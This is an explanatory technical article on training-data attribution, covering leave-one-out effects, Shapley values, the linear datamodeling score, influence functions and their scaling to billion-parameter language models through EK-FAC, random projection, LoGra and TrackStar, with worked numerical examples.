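# Training-data attribution: tracing what a model does back to the examples it learned from

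## What does it mean to trace a model's behavior to its training data?

Training-data attribution is the study of how individual training examples shape what a machine-learning model later does. An attribution method starts from one behavior, such as a sentence that a language model has written, and scores each training example by how much it contributed to that behavior. The idea comes from robust statistics, where Frank Hampel described in 1974 how far a single observation can move an estimate. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists uses of attribution that include selecting training data, tracing facts to training examples, defending against tampered data and pricing data.

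### How examples become a model

A model here is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program sets the parameters during a training run by working through a collection of training examples, which are passages of text for a language model and labeled pictures for an image classifier.

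For each example, the program computes a loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. The usual loss for language models is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a passage reads "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" and the model gave "Warsaw" a probability of 0.90, the loss on that word is about 0.1. If the probability were 0.33, the loss would be about 1.1. The program then computes the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. It moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then goes on to the next batch of examples.

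Language models are usually trained in more than one stage. Pretraining is the long first stage, on a huge and varied body of text. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, for example, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) pretrained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million passages of web text, about 160 billion tokens, and went through the collection twice. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage that starts from the pretrained parameters and uses a smaller set of chosen examples, such as model answers to questions.

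Most work on attribution relies on a counterfactual comparison between a model and the one that different training data would have produced. The comparison is needed because millions of passages adjusted the same parameters during training, and the model keeps no record of which ones led it to complete "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw".

### Weights, a learning algorithm and a measured output

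Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, use a notation that makes the comparison exact. Number the training examples from 1 to *n* and give each a weight $w_i$, which multiplies its loss during training. A weight of 1 means that the example takes part as usual, 0 means that it is absent, and 0.5 means that it counts half. The vector $w$ collects all the weights, and $\mathbf{1}$ stands for the ordinary training set, where every weight is 1. A learning algorithm $A$ turns the weighted data into parameters. It covers everything else about the run too, from the design of the model to the size of the steps. A measurement $\phi$ then reduces the trained model to a single number, the measured output:

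$$f(w) = \phi(A(w))$$

In the Warsaw case, the query, or the behavior to be explained, is the model's completion of "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", and the measured output is the loss on that word. The starting parameters and the order of the examples are random, so $f(w)$ is strictly an average over training runs.

For a straight line fitted by least squares, $f(w)$ has a formula, so we can calculate the effect of dropping a data point directly. A neural network has no such formula, so the only general way to find $f$ at a new set of weights is to train again.

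An attribution score depends on both the query and the number chosen to represent the model's output on it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on science questions after planting two kinds of bad example, some with wrong answers and some with explanations that belonged to other questions. They then used four attribution methods to look for the planted examples. When they measured the model's output on the answer token, detection of the wrong answers scored between 0.64 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect. When they measured the loss on the explanation instead, the same methods scored 0.11 to 0.13. The pattern reversed for the mismatched explanations, where one method scored 0.60 with the explanation loss and 0.24 with a measure of the answer.

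### Three ways to change the data

Suppose three pages in the training set bear on the query. Page A is an encyclopedia entry stating that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. Page B is a copy of that entry on another site. Page C is a news report on the Polish parliament, datelined Warsaw, that doesn't mention a capital. A model trained with all three pages included has a loss of 0.1 on "Warsaw". Removing only C from the training set raises the loss to 0.2. Removing only A or only B leaves it at 0.1, because the other page contains the same statement. Removing both A and B raises it to 1.1, and removing all three raises it to 1.2.

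The leave-one-out effect is the change in the measured output after someone removes one example and retrains:

$$\Delta_i = f(\mathbf{1} \text{ with } w_i = 0) - f(\mathbf{1})$$

The measured output is a loss, so a positive effect means that the example made "Warsaw" more likely. Page C has an effect of 0.1, and Pages A and B each have an effect of zero. By this measure, only the news report made "Warsaw" more likely, and the encyclopedia entry had no effect.

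Removing a group sets several weights to zero at once. Removing A and B together raises the loss by 1.0, though their separate effects sum to zero. The sum can also be too high. Scoring each page by what it contributes when the other copy is absent gives A and B 1.0 each, for a total of 2.0, twice the true effect. Many practical methods still add individual scores because doing so takes little computation. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) identifies over-counting of near-duplicates as a drawback of this shortcut.

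Researchers sometimes actually carry out group removal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a project called Deep Ignorance, which filtered text related to biological hazards out of a pretraining collection and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. The survey also reports that removal can change the effect of the remaining data. In one experiment, deleting some people's personal information could make a model memorize more of what remained about others.

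Infinitesimal reweighting measures how fast the output changes as the weight of example *i* moves slightly away from 1, without removing the example. This rate is the derivative $\partial f/\partial w_i$ at $w = \mathbf{1}$. The derivatives for all *n* examples form one gradient, which can sometimes be computed without any retraining, and linear extrapolation then gives an estimate of the effect of removal. But this estimate may be inaccurate. If A were the only page to state the fact, cutting its weight from 1 to 0.99 might leave the model's answer almost unchanged, while cutting it to 0 would leave the model without the fact.

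Li and colleagues compared removing examples with upweighting them on a simple image classifier, for which they could compute the counterfactuals accurately. The two interventions ranked the same training set differently, and the difference between the rankings changed with the size of the upweighting. Two attribution methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong, because they may be estimating different quantities.

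### Cause, support and credit

All three counterfactuals concern cause, meaning what the model would have done with other data. People who ask where an output came from often want something else. A reader who doubts the sentence about Warsaw wants a document that supports it. A publisher wants to know what share of the model's value to credit to its pages.

In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish between cause and support, both of which researchers have called "attribution". They call a source *corroborative* if its content supports the output, and *contributive* if the model would have behaved differently had it trained without that source. Support depends only on the content of the source and the output, so the source need not have been in the training set. For example, an atlas printed after the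 model was trained can support the statement about Warsaw.

The test for whether a source caused an answer can be strict or loose. Without page C, the probability of "Warsaw" falls from about 0.90 to 0.82, so the loss changes, but the model would still most likely answer "Warsaw". Worledge and colleagues propose a stricter test that counts a source only if the meaning of the answer changes without it. For example, suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. The source would count if a model retrained without it replied "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it replied "3,475,000 meters", which is the same distance.

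There is evidence that the passages that lead a real model to state a fact are not always the ones that support it. For their 8-billion-parameter model, Chang and colleagues found that ordinary text search was better at finding passages that state a fact, while their gradient-based method was better at finding passages that raise the model's probability of stating it. Many of the influential passages did state the fact, but others only strengthened general expectations about names, common entities or types of relation, much as page C does. The two kinds of ranking became more similar as models got larger and trained on more text.

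Credit needs a rule for dividing value as well as facts about cause. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, argue that leave-one-out effects fail as such a rule, and the two copies show why: A and B together account for nearly all of the improvement and would be paid nothing. They set three conditions. An example that never changes performance, whatever other data is present, gets zero. Two examples that always contribute equally get equal value. And when performance is a sum of separate scores, an example's value is the sum of its values for each. Up to a constant factor, only one formula meets all three, the Shapley value from game theory. It is an example's average added value over every order in which one could assemble the training set:

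$$\text{value}_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \left[V(\text{earlier examples and } i) - V(\text{earlier examples})\right]$$

Here $V$ is the performance of a model trained on the examples in question. In the Warsaw case, it can be the fall in loss from 1.2, the level without any of the pages. The three pages can be added in six orders. Page A adds 1.0 in the three orders where it comes before B and nothing in the rest, so its value is the average, 0.5. B's value is also 0.5. Page C adds 0.1 in every order, so its value is 0.1. The values sum to 1.1, the whole improvement.

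| Page | States the fact? | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, encyclopedia entry | Yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, copy of A | Yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| C, news report | No | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Atlas outside the training set | Yes | None | None |

Giving each page 0.5 may be unfair. Page A would have received 1.0 before the copy appeared, so the copying site takes half of the original author's share without adding any information. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) makes this objection and proposes a variant that accounts for which data derives from which. No experiment on the model could settle whether the equal split is fair, because people who disagree about it can still agree on every number that retraining would produce.

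### Why exact answers are out of reach

Measuring the leave-one-out effect of every training example requires one retraining per example, on top of the original run. For the 365 million passages of Chang and colleagues, even if each run took only an hour, doing them one after another would take about 42,000 years. Measuring every group of examples would take far more runs, since even a hundred documents contain some 75 million different groups of five. Exact Shapley values require a model for every possible subset of $n$ examples, or $2^n$ models, which is more than a billion for just 30 examples. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes leave-one-out and Shapley retraining as computationally prohibitive even for small models. Practical methods therefore estimate these values, and their users need some way to tell good estimates from bad ones.

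### The linear datamodeling score

The most common measure of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced. The tester draws random, equal-sized subsets of the training set and trains a model on each. For a query, the attribution method predicts each model's measured output by adding up the scores of the examples in that model's subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. It is 1 if the method ranks the retrained models in exactly the right order, around 0 if the ranking is no better than chance, and −1 if the ranking is exactly reversed. The tester usually averages the LDS over many queries.

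It makes no difference to the ranking if one compares changes from the full model instead of raw outputs. Say that a tester removes four different subsets, one at a time, and retrains after each removal:

| Removed subset | Predicted change | Rank | Actual change | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.9 | 4 |

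The ranks differ by one place for subsets 1 and 3 and agree for the other two, so the squared differences sum to 2. With $m = 4$ subsets,

$$\text{LDS} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{12}{60} = 0.8$$

The score does not measure whether the predicted changes are the right size. The method predicted 0.5 for subset 4, where the true change was 0.9, but this error did not lower its score. It would still have earned 0.8 if every prediction had been ten times smaller. The LDS also assumes that scores add up, and no pair of additive scores can reproduce the case of pages A and B, where removing either alone does nothing and removing both has a large effect. The test also requires retraining many models. Park and colleagues put the number at 100 to 500, which is feasible for a small classifier but not for pretraining a large language model.

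### The main families of methods

Text search ranks training passages by the words they share with the query, without using the model. Retraining on subsets trains many models on random parts of the data and infers each example's score from how their outputs differ. Gradient comparison scores an example by how closely the parameter step that lowers the loss on that example matches the step that would make the queried output more likely. Differentiation through the training run, the approach of Ilyas and Engstrom, works back through every update to compute how the measured output changes with the weight given to each training example. Influence functions estimate this kind of derivative from the finished model alone, using the curvature of the training loss around its final parameters.

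## How does an influence function estimate the effect of one example?

An influence function uses infinitesimal reweighting to estimate an example's leave-one-out effect without retraining the model.

### Origins in statistics

Statisticians developed the idea for estimates with only a few parameters. The jackknife, a standard tool, measures how variable an estimate is by leaving out each observation in turn and recomputing. In a Bell Laboratories memo, *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, Jaeckel (1972) proposed instead lowering each observation's weight slightly and taking the limit as the reduction shrinks to zero. For many estimates, the two procedures agree on the variance as the sample grows. Hampel (1974) used essentially the same derivative to study robustness, which is how well an estimate withstands small departures from the assumptions behind it.

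Regression researchers studied the related problem of finding the data points that most affect a fitted line. In *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, Cook (1977) developed a measure of each point's contribution to a least-squares fit. The formula that machine-learning researchers now use appears in the textbook *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1982). The datasets were tiny by later standards; one from 1980 had 24 observations and 10 parameters. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) showed how to compute the same quantity for much larger models.

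### Deriving the formula

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters and $L(z, \theta)$ for its loss on an example $z$. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

At a minimum, the gradient is zero, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$.

Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. Each example's ordinary share of the average is $1/n$, so this raises its weight $w_i$ from 1 to $1 + n\epsilon$. The minimum moves to new parameters $\theta_\epsilon$, where the gradient of the new total is zero:

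$$\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

Since this holds for every small $\epsilon$, the derivative of the left side with respect to $\epsilon$ must also be zero:

$$\left[\nabla^2 R(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla^2 L(z, \theta_\epsilon)\right]\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

At $\epsilon = 0$, the second term in the brackets vanishes and $\theta_\epsilon$ is just $\hat\theta$. The remaining matrix, $H = \nabla^2 R(\hat\theta)$, is the Hessian, which holds the second derivatives of the training loss and describes its curvature. Solving for the derivative gives

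$$\left.\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The negative gradient points in the direction that lowers the loss on $z$ fastest. The inverse Hessian lengthens the step in directions where the training loss is nearly flat and shortens it in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving far in those would make the model much worse on the other examples.

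The last step carries this movement over to the query $q$. By the chain rule, the loss on the query changes at the rate

$$\left.\frac{dL(q, \theta_\epsilon)}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla L(q, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the estimated leave-one-out effect is

$$\Delta_z \approx \frac{1}{n}\nabla L(q, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

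As with the true leave-one-out effect, a positive value means the example made the queried output more likely. Papers differ on the sign. Koh and Liang define influence as the derivative with respect to the example's weight, which is negative for helpful examples, while *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the sign given here. Many papers also drop the factor $1/n$, which does not affect the ranking of examples.

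The derivation depends on three assumptions:

- **A true minimum.** Training must have reached parameters where the gradient of the average loss is zero.
- **An invertible Hessian.** If the loss is completely flat in some direction, the formula cannot determine how far the parameters would move that way. Koh and Liang rule this out by assuming that the loss is strictly convex, or shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point.
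- **A small change.** The formula extends a straight line from $\epsilon = 0$ to $\epsilon = -1/n$, and the true path may bend.

As Sindlinger and colleagues note, neural networks usually violate the assumptions about the minimum and the Hessian.

### The mean of five numbers

The mean can be treated as a model with one parameter, $\theta$, and trained by hand. If the training examples are the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the loss on a number $x$ is half the squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(x - \theta)^2$, then the average loss is lowest when $\theta$ is the mean, 4. Without the 10, the mean is 2.5, so the true effect of removing it is a change in $\theta$ of −1.5.

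To compute the influence estimate, we first need the gradient of the loss on the 10, which is $\theta - x = 4 - 10 = -6$. The second derivative of the loss is 1 for every number, so $H = 1$. The parameter moves at a rate of $-(1)^{-1} \times (-6) = 6$ per unit of weight added to the 10. Removing the 10 means setting $\epsilon = -1/5$, so the estimated change in the parameter is $6 \times (-1/5) = -1.2$.

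The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of all five numbers. Removing the 10 takes away one fifth of that curvature, leaving 0.8, so the mean actually moves further, by $-1.2 / 0.8 = -1.5$.

For any least-squares fit, dividing the influence estimate of the parameter change by one minus the data point's leverage gives the exact change. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 20* (2015) defines a point's leverage as the rate at which the fitted value at that point changes when its observed value changes. Raising any one of the five numbers by 1 raises the mean by 0.2, so each has a leverage of 0.2.

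The correction is usually small, because the average leverage equals the number of fitted coefficients divided by the number of data points. For a line fitted to 1,000 points, that is 0.002. But leverage rises with a point's distance from the average of the predictor variable. At a leverage of 0.9, the uncorrected estimate is only a tenth of the true change.

Extending the estimate to a query adds another source of error. Suppose the query is the loss on a new number, 1. When the mean is 4, that loss is 4.5 and its gradient is 3, so the estimated effect of removing the 10 is $3 \times (-1.2) = -3.6$. The true change is −3.375. If the new number is 3, the estimate is −1.2, which is impossible because the loss starts at 0.5 and cannot fall below zero. The true change is −0.375. Both estimates have the right sign, but a straight line approximates a curved loss poorly when the parameter moves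 this far.

### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries. With $n$ training examples and $p$ parameters, computing it takes on the order of $np^2$ operations and inverting it takes another $p^3$, so Koh and Liang avoid both steps.

Rearranging the calculation makes it possible to apply the inverse Hessian only once, to the query's gradient, instead of to every training gradient. This gives a vector $s = H^{-1}\nabla L(q, \hat\theta)$. The score of each training example is the inner product of $s$ with that example's gradient.

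Finding $s$ requires only Hessian-vector products. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$. For a single example, software can compute it in about the time an ordinary gradient takes, without writing out the matrix $H$.

Conjugate gradients uses these products to solve $Ht = v$ by iteratively minimizing $\frac{1}{2}t^\top H t - v^\top t$, which is smallest at $t = H^{-1}v$. An exact solution can take as many steps as there are parameters, though far fewer usually give a good approximation. Each step still requires a pass through the whole training set.

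Stochastic estimation is faster because it uses one random example, or a small batch, at each step. It starts from $u_0 = v$ and repeats

$$u_j = v + (I - H)u_{j-1}$$

The method starts with $u = v$ and repeatedly replaces $u$ with $v + u - Hu$. If the sequence settles, then $Hu = v$, so $u = H^{-1}v$. With one parameter, $H = 0.5$ and $v = 1$, the sequence runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approaches 2, which is $1/0.5$. Koh and Liang replace $H$ at each step with the Hessian of a randomly drawn example, then average several runs to reduce the noise. If the loss has curvature greater than 1, the user has to scale it down first, or the sequence may diverge.

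Neural networks need one more adjustment, called damping, because their loss can curve downward in some directions even after long training. Damping adds a small constant $\lambda$ to every entry on the Hessian's diagonal. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a curvature of −0.002 becomes 0.008, and the matrix becomes invertible if $\lambda$ is larger than the size of the steepest downward curvature. Damping acts like a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters, so it also shrinks the estimated movement in nearly flat directions.

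Koh and Liang also consider training that stops before reaching a minimum. The remaining gradient then adds a term to the predicted parameter change. Near a minimum, this term is approximately the same whichever example gets the extra weight, so comparisons between examples can still be meaningful.

These solvers remain expensive for large models, and later work replaces them with structured approximations of the Hessian such as EK-FAC.

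### How well the estimates matched retraining

Koh and Liang first tested a logistic regression, a simple classifier that meets the assumptions. They trained it on 55,000 images of handwritten digits and chose a test image it misclassified. For each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, they retrained the model without that image. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. Stochastic estimation was also accurate with ten runs of 5,000 steps, fewer steps in total than there were training images.

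The harder test used a convolutional network, a type of neural network for images, with 2,616 parameters and a tenth of the training images. After 500,000 steps it had not converged, and its Hessian was not positive definite, so Koh and Liang used a damping constant of 0.01. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. This is good evidence that the method can work despite some violation of its assumptions. But the test was still fairly easy, because the network was tiny and each retraining run continued from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps instead of starting afresh.

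The method can also fail when the loss has a sharp corner. Koh and Liang trained a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss falls in a straight line and then becomes flat. The second derivative doesn't reflect how close an example is to the corner, so the estimates were much too large. When they replaced the corner with a smooth curve, only for the influence calculation, the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining rose to 0.95.

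Koh and Liang (2017) also used influence to choose changes to the training data, and checked the results by retraining. They trained only the top layer of an image network to distinguish dogs from fish, using 1,800 images. For each of 591 test images that the model classified correctly, they looked for a change to one training image, too small for a person to see, that would make the model misclassify the test image. They succeeded for 335 (57%). Changing ten training images worked for all but one.

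In another experiment, Koh and Liang deliberately skewed a hospital dataset. The original data on about 20,000 diabetic patients included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned to hospital within 30 days. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 children who had not returned, leaving three returns among four children, and the resulting model misclassified many children. The cause was not obvious from the model's coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. But on the prediction for a misclassified child, the four children left in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

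Influence scores can also help find label errors. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10% of the emails in a spam dataset, then ranked each email by its influence on its own loss. Checking emails in that order repaired the dataset faster than checking those with the highest loss first.

### What positive and negative scores mean

A positive score means that an example supports the output the user chose to measure, whether or not that output is correct. In the dog and fish experiment, some of the images that most helped the network recognize a fish were pictures of dogs. An example with the same label as the query can also have a negative score. Koh and Liang found many such cases in a classifier trained to tell 1s from 7s, where some training images of a 7 made the model less likely to recognize another 7.

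Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, tested the signs on BERT, an early language model from Google. They measured the loss on the model's own prediction, so a positive score means that the example made the model more confident, even in a wrong answer. They fine-tuned one model to judge whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion, and another to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each had 10,000 training examples. For each test input, they removed a tenth of the examples, retrained with five random seeds and recorded the average change in the model's confidence:

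| Examples removed | Opinion task | Inference task |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive scores | −6.00% | −11.62% |
| Most negative scores | +0.17% | +2.01% |
| Scores nearest zero | −1.30% | +1.01% |
| Random | −1.67% | +0.13% |

The positive scores passed this test clearly. The evidence for the negative scores is weaker. Removing those examples raised confidence only slightly, and on the inference task, removing examples with scores near zero raised it almost as much. The experiment removed 1,000 examples at a time, so it cannot show whether any single score was accurate.

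In one inference query, the model correctly predicted that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". One of the strongest supporting examples paired "Because you're having fun" with an exact copy of itself, and another paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". In the strongest opposing examples, the two sentences also shared many words but had the opposite label. This pattern suggests that the model was relying on shared words rather than on who encouraged whom. Han and colleagues caution that finding such a pattern among the influential examples does not prove that the model used it.

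## How can influence be computed for models with billions of parameters?

The influence formula takes a lot of computation because of the inverse Hessian and the training gradients. Iterative solvers for the inverse Hessian can need thousands of steps for each query. Ranking a whole pretraining collection also requires a gradient for every passage in it. Computing all these gradients takes about as much work as pretraining the model, and a simple program would repeat that work for every query.

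Before 2023, the largest models with published influence estimates were image models of 300 million parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) reduced the required computation enough to study a language model with 52 billion parameters.

### The Gauss-Newton Hessian

Grosse and colleagues started by replacing the Hessian with a better-behaved matrix. A network's parameters determine its outputs, and the outputs determine the loss. Applying the chain rule twice therefore splits the Hessian into two parts:

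$$H = G + R, \qquad G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i^\top H_i^{\text{out}} J_i$$

Here $J_i$ contains the derivatives of the outputs on example $i$ with respect to the parameters, and $H_i^{\text{out}}$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. The matrix $G$, called the Gauss-Newton Hessian, is what the curvature would be if the outputs were linear in the parameters. The approximation drops the remainder $R$, which comes from the outputs' nonlinearity.

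For a model with one parameter $\theta$, output $\theta^2$ and loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta^2 - 2)^2$, the second derivative of the loss at $\theta = 0.5$ is −2.5, so the loss curves downward and the influence formula makes no sense. This second derivative is the sum of the Gauss-Newton part, $G = (2\theta)^2 = 1$, and a remainder of −3.5. For the usual losses, $G$ never curves downward, so adding any positive damping makes it invertible. The remainder shrinks as the output approaches its target, and here it is zero when $\theta^2 = 2$.

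For language models, $G$ also equals the average outer product of the gradient with itself when the next tokens are sampled from the model's own predictions instead of taken from the training text. $G$ can therefore be estimated with ordinary gradient calculations.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

The matrix is still far too large. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its block of the Hessian has about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries. At four bytes each, storing them would take more than a petabyte.

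Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, shrinks the matrix with two simplifications. It ignores curvature that links weights in different layers, which leaves one block per layer to invert. It then approximates each block with two small matrices.

For a single token, the gradient for the weight from input $i$ to output $j$ is $a_i s_j$, where $a_i$ is the value of the input and $s_j$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The curvature linking two weights is therefore the average of $a_i a_{i'} s_j s_{j'}$. K-FAC replaces this average of a product with a product of averages:

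$$\mathbb{E}[a_i a_{i'} s_j s_{j'}] \approx \mathbb{E}[a_i a_{i'}]\,\mathbb{E}[s_j s_{j'}]$$

The averages over inputs form a matrix $A$, and those over output derivatives form a matrix $S$. Each is 4,096 by 4,096, so together they hold 33.6 million numbers. Their Kronecker product, $A \otimes S$, contains every entry of $A$ multiplied by every entry of $S$, but the program never has to write it out. Its inverse is $A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$. If $V$ is the query's gradient for the layer, arranged as a matrix with a row for each output, applying the inverse gives $S^{-1} V A^{-1}$.

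The approximation is exact if inputs and output derivatives are statistically independent, which they often are not. Suppose a layer has one input, $a$, and one output, with derivative $s$, and that $a$ and $s$ are both 1 on half the tokens and both 3 on the rest. The gradient, $as$, is then 1 or 9, and its average square is 41. K-FAC instead multiplies the averages of $a^2$ and $s^2$, which are both 5, and this gives 25.

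Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC), from 2018, repairs this error in four steps:

1. Estimate $A$ and $S$ from a sample of text.
2. Find the eigenvectors of each matrix, which are perpendicular directions that the matrix stretches without turning. Pairing them gives 16.8 million directions for the layer's weights.
3. Measure the average squared gradient along each of these directions. K-FAC would multiply two eigenvalues instead. In the one-weight example, the measured value is the correct 41.
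4. For each query, express the gradient in these directions, divide each component by its measured curvature plus the damping, and convert back.

The first three steps happen once per model, and a new query needs only some matrix multiplications. But for this layer, EK-FAC has to hold two matrices of eigenvectors and one of curvatures in memory, which together contain three times as many numbers as the layer has weights. Another drawback is that it uses K-FAC's directions, which may not be the true ones.

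### Reaching 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four language models from the AI company Anthropic, with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They analyzed only the multilayer-perceptron layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. They treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed.

On small networks and on the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the older stochastic estimation method. On the small networks, it was also orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries. Accuracy was measured against the result of adjusting the trained model under a penalty for moving away from where it started, not against a model retrained from scratch, so this test shows only that EK-FAC solves the approximate problem well.

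The training gradients still had to be computed, and Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce that computation. One was a text search that kept the 10,000 passages sharing the most distinctive words with the query. The search takes little compute, but it discards influential passages that don't share the query's words, and in the larger models many influential passages didn't.

The other was query batching, which computes each training gradient once and compares it with many queries before discarding it. All the query gradients must then fit in memory, so Grosse and colleagues compressed each query's gradient matrix to rank 32, storing it as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, that takes 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and the influence scores barely changed. They could then scan at least 10 million unfiltered passages for a query, still only a fraction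 of the pretraining data.

### Random projection

Each new batch of queries requires another pass over the training text unless the training gradients have been saved to disk. A single gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, so saving all of them is only possible if they are compressed.

Random projection compresses a gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix with far fewer rows than the model has parameters. For example, the gradients (3, 1) and (2, 4) have an inner product of 10. A row of random signs turns each gradient into one number. With the signs (+, +), the numbers are 4 and 6, and their product is 24. With (+, −), they are 2 and −2, and their product is −4. The other two sign patterns give the same products, so the average is 10, which equals the inner product. This works for vectors of any length because terms that pair different positions are added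 as often as they are subtracted, so they cancel on average.

A projection to $k$ numbers averages $k$ such products. For two nearly unrelated gradients of length 1, the typical error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, regardless of how many parameters the model has. That is 0.016 with 4,096 numbers and 0.004 with 65,536.

Influence functions need more than inner products, though, because they also involve an inverse. Projection methods usually compress the Hessian too and compute

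$$(Pg_q)^\top (PHP^\top)^{-1}(Pg_z)$$

where $P$ is the projection matrix and $g_q$ and $g_z$ are the gradients of the query and the training example. The standard justification is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that a random projection nearly preserves the distances within a fixed set of vectors. As *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) points out, this guarantee does not cover inversion. Inverting a matrix magnifies its flattest directions, where a small error can become a large one.

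Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) argue in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that damping already suppresses the flat directions, those with low curvature. Under their assumptions about the size of the gradients, a direction with curvature $c$ contributes in proportion to $c/(c+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the damping. With damping of 0.01, that is 0.99 for a curvature of 1 but only 0.01 for a curvature of 0.0001, so discarding the flat directions loses little. But a random projection does not selectively discard flat directions. When Choe and colleagues chose the projection to keep the directions with the highest curvature, accuracy improved on two image tasks but not on the language model GPT-2.

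### Storing compressed gradients

The projection matrix can be too large to store. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a matrix that projects gradients to about 4,000 numbers would occupy 128 terabytes. LoGra, the method of Choe and colleagues, cuts this to about 1 gigabyte by using the same structure as K-FAC. Since each token's gradient is a product of layer inputs and output derivatives, LoGra projects those two vectors separately and multiplies the results. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it can reduce each vector to 64 numbers, which gives a compressed gradient of 4,096 numbers without forming the full one.

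Choe and colleagues compared LoGra with EK-FAC on Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, using a billion tokens of web text. On one A100 graphics processor, EK-FAC scored 12.2 pairs of query and training passage per second. LoGra scored 79,004, about 6,500 times as many, because it read stored gradients instead of recomputing them. Choe and colleagues estimated that EK-FAC would take 11,300 processor-hours to handle 256 queries, which would cost about \$45,000 at the \$4 an hour they quote. At its measured speeds, LoGra would take about 60 hours to prepare the gradients and 2 hours to score them, which would cost about \$250.

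The stored gradients took 3.5 terabytes, though. At that rate, storing gradients for Llama 3's 15 trillion pretraining tokens would take more than 50 petabytes. LoGra was also slightly less accurate than EK-FAC in retraining tests on small models.

Chang and colleagues did cover an entire pretraining collection, the 160 billion tokens behind their 8-billion-parameter model. Their method, TrackStar, turns each gradient into a compressed vector

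$$v(z) = R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

and scores a passage by the inner product of its vector with the query's, after scaling both to length 1. $V$ is the typical squared gradient of each parameter, which the training software already tracks. Dividing by its square root stops a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating. The projection $P$ then reduces the result to 65,536 numbers.

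The matrix $R$ (unrelated to the remainder above) approximates the Hessian of the compressed gradients. Both vectors are multiplied by $R^{-1/2}$, so their inner product contains $R^{-1}$, as the influence formula requires. Chang and colleagues estimate $R$ from both training passages and queries, giving the queries a weight of 0.90 or 0.99. Their queries about facts followed fixed templates, such as "is located in the following country", and the top results had tended to echo the template. Weighting the queries in $R$ reduces the effect of whatever they all have in common.

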